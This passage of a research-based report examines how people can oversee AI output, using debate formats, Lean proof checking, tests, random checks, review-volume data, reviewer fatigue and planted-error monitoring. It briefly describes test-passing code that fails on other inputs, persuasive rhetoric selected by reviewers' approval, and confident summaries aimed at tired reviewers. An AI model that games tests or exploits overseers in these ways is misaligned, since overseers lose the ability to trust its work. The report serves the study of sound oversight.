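However, the time controls were weaker than they sound. The minimum for a whole debate was only 61 to 83 seconds, based on a reading speed of 600 words a minute, so someone could read every word quickly, vote without thinking and stay in the sample. The experimenters also did not vary the time, so more time might still have reduced the effect of the rhetoric.

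The result doesn't prove that comprehension was the limit. The experimenters kept a rewritten debate only if at least one of six language models changed its verdict toward the rewritten side and none changed the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and ordinary arguments may have less effect. Training on reviewers' approval could similarly select for persuasive rhetoric, so the figure is still relevant to AI developers. The longer version also included a real extra reason, which can properly change a verdict. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Some participants may also have understood the arguments well enough but not made the effort to weigh them for 50 cents.

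Even without the rewriting, accuracy was close to chance. In the four original debates, 37 of 72 people chose the right side. People were right 63% of the time when the true accuser spoke first and 41% when the true accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but each story had the same order in all its debates, so the two stories in which the true accuser spoke first may simply have been easier.

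Spotting the rhetoric didn't make people more accurate. The 88 participants who correctly identified the rewritten side were less likely to have voted for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others), but they were right about the culprit just as often. They were asked about bias after voting, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Warning the administrator about persuasive language could therefore make them reject more arguments without helping them find the faulty ones.

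People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of those who gave other reasons. Most of those who cited physical evidence had read one of the two easier stories, so the real advantage of citing it is probably smaller than this gap. The result still fits with Parrish and colleagues' finding that quotations helped their reviewers when arguments did not.

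### Three reviewers and a vote

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several reviewers do better than one. After the experiments, they put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and treated each person's verdict as a vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest for human reviewers in the study.

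Confidence weighting got only two more groups right than simple majority voting, so it may not have helped at all. Voting itself helped about as much as arithmetic predicts. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual reviewers were right about 59% of the time after the debate, and a majority of three such reviewers would be right about 63% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Reaching 90% would take about 40 independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time, and even 40 may not be enough if they share a misconception. A hospital would do better to make each reviewer more accurate first.

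More time to talk after the debate evidently did little for people who had no new evidence to discuss. In one experiment, 127 people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, people discussed the question with two models that argued for opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

In panels of copies of one model, requiring members to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Members in the minority were much more likely to change their answer than those in the majority. Nobody required the human groups to agree, but the model result is a reason to collect votes before discussion.

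It is less clear whether to trust confident reviewers. In Carro and colleagues' pooled results from debates, people were right 61% of the time overall and 75% when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. But in Liu and colleagues' study, people with the highest confidence were right less than half the time. Before weighting votes by confidence, a hospital should use planted errors to test whether its own reviewers' confidence predicts their accuracy.

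### Letting the models narrow the dispute

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models try to settle their disagreement instead of trying to win. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. After each exchange, either model may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and the reviewer then gives a verdict. For the dosing argument, they might reduce nine pages to the question of whether a clearance figure from people with healthy kidneys applies to people with weak kidneys.

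On expert-level questions, weaker language models acting as reviewers were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. This doesn't show that human reviewers would benefit.

The paper's analysis also suggests that much of the gain can come without better judgment by the reviewer. If the reviewer nearly always accepts an answer on which the models agree, then approximately

accuracy = P(models agree on the right answer) + *q* × P(models still disagree),

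where *q* is the chance that the reviewer picks the right side of a remaining dispute. In a debate the models never agree, so accuracy is just *q*. If *q* is the same in both methods, the new one does better whenever agreeing models are right more often than *q*. Suppose the models agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on the wrong one 20% of the time and otherwise still disagree. With *q* = 0.6, accuracy is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 72%, compared with 60% for debate.

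In that example, however, the reviewer approves every error on which the models agree. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models honestly try to find the truth, which is part of what oversight is supposed to check. A hospital could use the method to find the crux, but someone should still check a sample of the cases in which the models agree.

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement in which a critic could endorse or dispute another model's answer. Their reviewers were also models. The critic helped in three of five pairings, where it reduced approvals of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. In those pairings, the critic was better than the reviewer at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the reviewer checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

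### Choosing the format

Access to evidence should come first. Each side should have to back its claims about the trial with exact quotations, and the administrator should be able to open the source and look up unfamiliar facts. Reviewers with verified quotations were right in 84% of debates in Michael and colleagues' study, while reviewers with only assertions were right in 58% in Carro and colleagues' study. The two studies' tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but Parrish and colleagues found that quotations helped within a single experiment.

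Short turns seem reasonable, because people benefited from debates with turns of 100 to 125 words. None of these trials compared different lengths, though, and an objection that depends on several pages may need longer turns. The hospital could start with one argument, one objection and one reply. The administrator shouldn't give a verdict before reading the reply, since stopping after the first round was a common mistake in Michael and colleagues' debates. They also suggest requiring another round after a reviewer changes sides, so the debaters can answer the reviewer's new reasoning. Alternating which side speaks first is an easy precaution against any effect of order.

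For important decisions, three reviewers can vote separately, with a simple majority deciding.

The hospital can test the format by randomly assigning arguments with planted errors to either debate or ordinary review. If debate reduces the share of errors that reviewers approve from 40% to 16%, as in the calculation from Michael and colleagues' results, about 50 planted errors in each format should be enough to detect the difference. The test should also include sound arguments, because an opponent can talk reviewers out of a correct answer. None of these trials tested whether an opponent removes the need for extra time or only makes that time more useful, but the hospital could find out by giving half the reviewers in each format twice as long.

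## Pass checks to a machine

A reviewer who judges a debate still has to follow it well enough to pick a winner. For some claims, software can do the checking, and the reviewer can accept the result without following the argument. The best examples come from mathematics, where AI models now write proofs too long for anyone to read and a program checks every line.

### How a proof assistant works

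A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. AI developers mostly use one called Lean. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition of proof that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, if line 3 is P and line 8 is "P implies Q", then line 9 may be Q. Checking line 9 only requires comparing symbols, so it doesn't depend on what P means. Lean has more rules than this but applies them just as mechanically.

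It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, points out in *Lean* (2026) that users have to trust only Lean's small kernel, and that other programs can check the same proof independently. But kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 a false proof got past both Lean's kernel and an outdated independent one, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). It is therefore worth running two up-to-date checkers.

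Clearer writing and smaller steps reduce the effort a reviewer needs to understand the work. A proof assistant removes that effort for the part it checks, because a reviewer who knows nothing about the subject gets the same verdict as an expert. The people who prepare the proof may not need to understand all of it either. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified it without fully understanding it.

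Outside reviewers still need enough computing power to run the check. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he writes that his own machine ran out of memory and that he could run the check only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But it is much easier to get more computer memory than to find more people who understand number theory.

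### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

The largest case so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Doing two of these rotations in a row gives one of the 24, and every rotation can be undone. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them all, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

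The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Someone who read 20 pages a day would need two years to finish it, and would also have to understand it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a complete computer-checked version. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

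The work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Axiom's version proves it in a different way. Experts had relied on this literature for decades, so the case shows that errors can survive a great deal of expert reading. It doesn't measure how often expert readers miss errors, since nobody counted the ones they caught.

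Nobody has to read the 43.1 million lines to know that the proof is correct, but someone does have to read the formal statement of the theorem. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. The proof has about 7,700 lines for each of the 5,600 lines of definitions, so machine checking removes nearly all of the reading. Reading the definitions would still take an expert 93 hours at a minute a line.

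Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If a faulty definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would have been false, and no proof would have passed. But this argument doesn't rule out a faulty definition that lets extra groups onto the list, because that would make the statement weaker and easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof. One precaution would be to prove known facts about each definition, such as that the group defined as the Monster, the largest sporadic group, has the right number of elements (about 8 × 10⁵³).

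### Proving the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem has a much shorter statement, but even that is easy to get wrong. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because a proof of it would pass. If someone typed *n* = 4 instead of *n* ≥ 3, Lean would accept a proof that covered only the case Fermat proved in the seventeenth century.

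Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how AI agents wrote a complete 13-million-line proof in 11 days. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, a library whose contents experts check carefully. So a reviewer has to understand only one line, which other people have already checked.

The 29,511 intermediate theorems needed no such care. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, records that an agent approved a lemma that was false as written, and that another agent then found a counterexample. If the second agent had missed the error too, agents would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but Lean would not have accepted a proof. Anthropic did have to recheck how the theorems fitted together, because the agents' platform had checked each one separately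 and assumed that the theorems it depended on were true. Under that kind of check, two theorems that depend on each other can both pass without either being proved.

A label such as "checked in Lean" can therefore mislead a reviewer who doesn't ask what Lean checked. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

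The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. An AI model that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the translation, so it can repair or replace a faulty step. The theorem is still proved, but readers of the paper may learn an argument that nobody has checked.

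A team that writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof can make the same mistake in each. Anyone who wants to trust the statement without studying it can therefore look for one that somebody outside the team wrote. For example, a page on Reservoir, Lean's package site, describes a proof that every finite group of odd order is solvable. The organisers of a public benchmark had already posted their own statement of this theorem, and their software checked the proof against it.

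New results rarely come with an independent statement, so experts have to judge the one the prover wrote. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (2026), the programmer Dan Abramov, who calls himself a "math noob", describes using AI for a month to prove a conjecture that John Conway had posed 50 years earlier. Lean checked the proof, so Abramov didn't need to understand it, but he still asked a few people who knew both Lean and the field whether the statement was correct.

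### When people check the proof themselves

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. It gives a method for finding the set of links that connects a network with the smallest total weight. The method makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. The three credited an AI model with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

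Having people check a proof takes more understanding than having a machine check it, and is less certain. When Andrew Wiles presented his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians worked on it intensively for two months before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. But people who have worked through a proof know why the result is true, and they can simplify the proof for everyone else.

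DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think a proof is worth having because of this human work. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising, generalising and absorbing it, and a flood of unreadable proofs will use up the attention this requires. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, a news report about the AI solution of another famous problem, Brumfiel (2026) also asks whether anyone will ever understand the solution.

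This is a strong argument about what mathematics is for, but a weaker one about review. A formal proof of the right statement is enough for someone who only has to decide whether to accept a result, but someone who has to adapt the result needs to know why it holds. If the dosing schedule had come with a perfect proof, the administrator could have approved it, but a doctor whose patient didn't quite fit the schedule would still have wanted the reasons. Anthropic also thinks formal proofs should not replace explanations people can understand, although it expects such proofs may be the only way to keep up with AI's output.

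### What tests and random checks miss

Most AI output comes without a formal proof, but software can often run a weaker check. The most common is to test a program on examples. Suppose a program tries to find the cheapest network connecting a set of towns. It adds the cheapest link from each town, then repeatedly adds the cheapest link out of each connected group until all the towns are connected. This works whenever all the links have different costs, so the program could pass thousands of tests with random costs. But it can fail when costs are equal. If the links between towns A, B and C all cost 1, the program may pick the link to B for A, the link to C for B, and the link to A for C, building three links when two would connect the towns.

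Tests give little evidence about inputs nobody tried. If a program fails on one input in a million, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. A model can also learn to write programs that pass the tests but fail on other inputs, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained one on easy tests.

A proof covers every input, but only for the property that someone wrote down. The faulty program passes if the specification requires only that the links connect every town, but nobody can prove the program correct if the specification also requires the cheapest set of links that does so.

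de Moura gives a real example in which an AI model translated zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean. The translation passed the existing tests, and the model then proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and decompressing it returns the original. This is a useful guarantee, but a program that leaves every file exactly as it is would also satisfy it. The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, or readable by other people's software. Ordinary tests can cover some of those gaps, so it makes sense to keep them after proving a program correct.

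Random checks are more reliable than tests when the mathematics guarantees how often they catch an error. One such check uses a random column of zeros and ones to verify a matrix product. In the example below, a model multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model's answer has 51 instead of 50. The software multiplies the second matrix by the random column, multiplies the first matrix by the result, and compares this with the model's answer multiplied by the same column.

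| Random column | Through the two original tables | Through the model's answer | Error caught? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Two of the four columns miss the error, so a random check misses it half the time. Twenty independent checks would all miss it less than one time in a million, provided the model can't predict the columns. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while twenty random checks take about 60 million. A computer carries out each check so reliably that it can repeat the check this often with almost no risk of rejecting a correct answer.

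Repeating the check can't show that the model multiplied the right tables. If one table held clearance rates from people with healthy kidneys, a correct product would still lead to the wrong dose.

### Writing down what counts as correct

Much of what people ask AI for has no such checker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* leaves out statements without a definite truth value, and "this is the best schedule for our patients" is probably one of them. Research depends on similar judgments. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes scientists who hand literature searches, experiments and drafting to AI agents but still do the quality control. Software can confirm that an analysis ran correctly, but not that the question was worth asking or the experiment was a good way to answer it.

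Software can check parts of the dosing argument, such as its arithmetic and whether its quotations match their sources. It could also catch the error on page six if the hospital required every trial cited for drug clearance to have enrolled patients with the same kidney function as those the schedule is for. A program could then compare the descriptions of the two groups of patients. But only someone who knows why kidney function matters can write that requirement, so the hospital still needs the pharmacologist.

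The pharmacologist has to do this only once. If writing and testing the rule takes four hours and the hospital receives 200 similar arguments, that comes to a little over a minute per argument, compared with fifteen minutes to check each trial by hand. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* takes the same approach to software. When the task is to translate a program without changing what it does, one definition of "the same behaviour" covers every program, so the human work doesn't grow with the amount of code. But faults in the old program carry over, because the old program defines what counts as correct.

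A rule catches only the problems its author thought of. A rule about kidney function won't flag a trial that excluded people taking another common medicine, and reviewers may be less likely to look for that problem once the software has passed the argument. Before relying on a rule, the hospital should test it on arguments with many kinds of deliberate error and have a second pharmacologist examine the ones that pass.

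## Plan for volume, fatigue and lost skill

Automatic checks reduce how much people have to read in each argument, but AI can produce many more arguments. If the hospital's model writes 200 arguments a week and each takes half an hour to review, the reviews take 100 hours a week.

A high volume of arguments is the strongest case for treating time as the limit. The share of errors a hospital catches is the share of arguments that someone reviews, multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers find in them. If reviewers read a tenth of the arguments and find half the errors in those, they catch 5% of the total. Finding every error in that tenth would raise this to only 10%, while reading all the arguments and still finding half the errors would raise it to 50%. Training and clearer writing help only with the arguments that someone reads.

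Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, sees the same problem in academic publishing, where one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. Reviewers used to treat polished prose as a sign of careful work, but AI can now produce it with little effort, so polish no longer helps them decide which papers deserve a close reading. Kostakos offers no data for this argument, and the best measurements come from software.

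### Three times the code, half as many reviewers again

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

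The company's total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| | Before the increase | By 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
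| Time within which 90% of the commented changes were finished | 63 hours | 73 hours, after a peak of 114 |

Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers may have read some of these changes carefully, since good code needs no comment, but it seems unlikely that they read all the extra ones that way.

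The company kept up by letting changes bypass human review, and the careful reviews that remained never returned to their earlier speed. Reviewers may have lacked time, but they may also have run out of energy or interest first, since He and colleagues did not measure how many hours people spent reviewing. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have found them harder to follow, or their authors may have replied more slowly because they had more changes in progress.

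### What the revert rate can show

The share of changes that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if thinner review had let through a lot of code that visibly broke things, developers would have had to undo more of it. They were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human comments may seldom have prevented this kind of failure.

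However, developers revert a faulty change only after they notice the fault and trace it to that change. Suppose that 4% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them, which gives a revert rate of 2%. If less thorough review raises the faulty share to 6%, but developers who know the code less well notice only a third of the faults, the revert rate is still 2%, while the share of changes that leave a fault in the product doubles from 2% to 4%.

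He and colleagues warn that counting reverts and quick fixes misses incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all changes stays stable. The researchers estimate that AI use raised each developer's reverts to 1.4 times their earlier number and total changes to 1.8 times. This kind of measure would be even worse for a hospital, because harm from a wrong dose is slow to trace.

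### How volume makes each review harder

A longer queue takes more time to review, and it can also make each item harder to judge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent, which carries out many steps on its own, keeps asking its user for permission to continue. After enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. They also lose track of the agent's work, because they have to remember its plan, what it has done and what it is doing now. Over a longer period, they may lose the skill to do the work themselves. In terms of internal cost, fatigue reduces willingness, losing track adds cognitive load, and lost skill reduces capacity.

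The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that models trained on the approvals of tired people could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next review worse. Their paper reviews other people's research and doesn't test whether this happens.

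In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about supervising agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Several said that code they hadn't written was slower to check. One spent quite a while trying to understand the code before changing something as small as a font size. An agent asked to fix one problem might also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to reread everything after each fix, which means four full readings for a change that needs three corrections.

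The developers rarely watched agents at work. To get through the results afterwards, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

The first three mainly save time and effort. People trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects because they lack knowledge, so they check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer, however, read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how it worked.

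These accounts are self-reported, and Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company, and most gave their agents small tasks. The hospital can still avoid some of the rereading participants described. When the model revises a dosing argument, software can mark every changed sentence so the pharmacologist doesn't have to compare two nine-page versions.

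### When more review makes things worse

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how reviewer fatigue could affect a system that sends risky actions to a person. A program scores the risk of 125 actions proposed by a coding agent and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity. After that, the chance of a correct judgment falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60% chance of being right on the 45th review.

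| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything is worse in each case because harmless actions use up attention that the dangerous ones need. The percentages can't be applied to a hospital, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve and about two thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, far more than in most real work. The simulated reviewer also never rests. If a break restores attention, the hospital can stop each session before fatigue sets in and pay for more sessions. That would turn an internal limit, the reviewer's attention, back into an external one, the money for review time.

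### Do reviewers lose their skill?

The best experiment on skill studied people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, and the chatbot group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

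The gap was smallest on questions about reading code and largest on questions about finding faults in it, which is worrying for oversight. People without the chatbot had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to find faults.

How people used the chatbot also seemed to matter. The four who had it write all their code scored 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

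A pharmacologist with twenty years' experience instead risks losing an existing skill. Shen and Tamkin tested people straight after a single short task, and nobody in the experiment had to approve or reject an AI system's work. Longer studies have other weaknesses. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week experiment by Jošt and colleagues in which 32 undergraduates learned a web-programming tool. Those who relied more on AI acquired less skill, but this could be because struggling students turn to AI more often.

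*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them entered in-person contests that ban AI. The results fit the idea that skill suffers when AI replaces practice and may grow when AI adds to it. The contests' qualifying rounds appear to let in people who use AI alongside practice and keep out those who use it in place of it. The study was observational, so other differences between the two groups could explain the results. By Yao's argument, two reviewers can produce the same work with AI but differ in what they could do without it, so a hospital has to test them without it.

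Some people expect the problem to fade as users adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks that person to authorise a chain of actions as it happens. Their point about mental load is fair, but it doesn't show that skills will decline. There is moderately good evidence that AI can stop people from learning, but only thin evidence that experienced reviewers get worse at catching errors, and none of these studies measured how quickly that might happen.

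### A weekly schedule

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular practice without AI, but give no numbers. The numbers below are a starting point for the hospital to adjust once it has measured its own reviewers.

Suppose a team of three pharmacologists has 200 arguments to review each week. Each pharmacologist reviews four days a week, in two two-hour sessions a day with a long break between them, and spends half an hour on each argument. Each can therefore review 8 arguments a day and 32 a week, so the team can review 96 of the 200.

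| Type of argument | Reviews per week | How the hospital picks them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalated | 60 | A failed automatic check, a step that a second model disputes, an unfamiliar drug, or a risk of serious harm |
| Sampled | 24 | At random from the other 140 |
| Planted errors | 12 | Four for each reviewer, spread across days and times |

The remaining 116 arguments go out with only automatic checks. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which code changes can skip human review, and the hospital should do the same for its arguments. If a mistake in any of the 116 could seriously hurt a patient, this schedule isn't good enough. Each reviewer has time for 28 real arguments a week, so the hospital would need eight reviewers to read all 200, or it could ask the model for fewer arguments.

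The random sample shows whether the hospital is escalating the right arguments. Suppose reviewers find no errors in five weeks of samples, or 120 arguments. By a rough statistical rule, the rate of errors they can detect is then plausibly no higher than 3/120, or 2.5%. If they catch only 80% of errors, the true rate could be about 3.1%, so three or four faulty arguments a week could still go out unread. If reviewers do find an error in the sample, the hospital should escalate similar arguments.

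On the fifth day, the pharmacologists work out dosing schedules without AI. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, compares this to pilots having to fly regularly without autopilot. Reviewing on that day instead would raise each person's total from 32 arguments to 40. Reviewing 32 arguments at an 80% detection rate catches as many errors as reviewing 40 at 64%. Unless the schedules written that day are useful in themselves, the practice day is therefore worthwhile only if detection would fall below 64% without it. Half a day of practice is a reasonable compromise until the hospital knows whether its reviewers' skills are fading.

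### How many planted errors reveal a decline

Suppose the hospital has carefully measured its reviewers' detection rate at 80%. It can then count the misses in each batch of 30 planted errors and investigate when there are ten or more.

| True detection rate | Chance of ten or more misses in 30 |
| --- | --- |
| 80% (no decline) | 6% |
| 70% | 41% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 50% | 98% |

A reviewer who gets four planted errors a week takes almost eight weeks to complete a batch, while the whole team takes two and a half. The hospital will therefore notice a problem that affects everyone much sooner than one that affects a single person. Smaller declines take longer to find. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 70%, the hospital needs about 110 planted errors, or nine weeks of the team's results.

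Fatigue within the day is harder still to detect. Distinguishing an 80% detection rate in the morning from 60% in the afternoon takes about 80 planted errors in each period, which is more than three months' worth. It makes sense to limit session length from the start instead of waiting for proof that reviewers are tired.

When a reviewer reaches ten misses, the hospital can move them to other work for a week and then, at the start of a morning, test them on 20 new planted errors mixed with sound arguments. If detection has recovered, the cause was probably fatigue, and shorter sessions or more frequent rotation should help. If it hasn't, the reviewer should try the same kind of work without AI. A reviewer who can no longer do it needs retraining, and a colleague should take over the escalated arguments in the meantime. A reviewer who does it well but still misses errors may be choosing not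 to check, which the hospital can test by offering a bonus for catching errors. Even for reviewers who haven't reached ten misses, a test without AI every three months seems prudent, though no study supports that exact interval.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews getting shorter while approvals stay constant, fewer disagreements with the AI, and fewer requests for information. These signs take almost no effort to collect but are ambiguous, since a better model would also give people less to disagree with. Such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and managers may be tempted to use the results in performance reviews. Reviewers who fear being marked down for missing an error may start rejecting anything doubtful, so the hospital should also track how many sound arguments they reject.

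### What EU law asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, but it sets no numbers. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, override it and stay alert to their tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, as quoted by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

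These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also weakened a more general duty in Article 4, which had required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Organisations now have to take measures to support that understanding.

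The wording of Article 26 did not change. It doesn't specify how an organisation should show that its overseers are competent, or how often it should check. Recent results from planted errors and unaided tests are better evidence than a training certificate that a pharmacologist can still catch a wrong dose, because the certificate only shows what the pharmacologist once learned.
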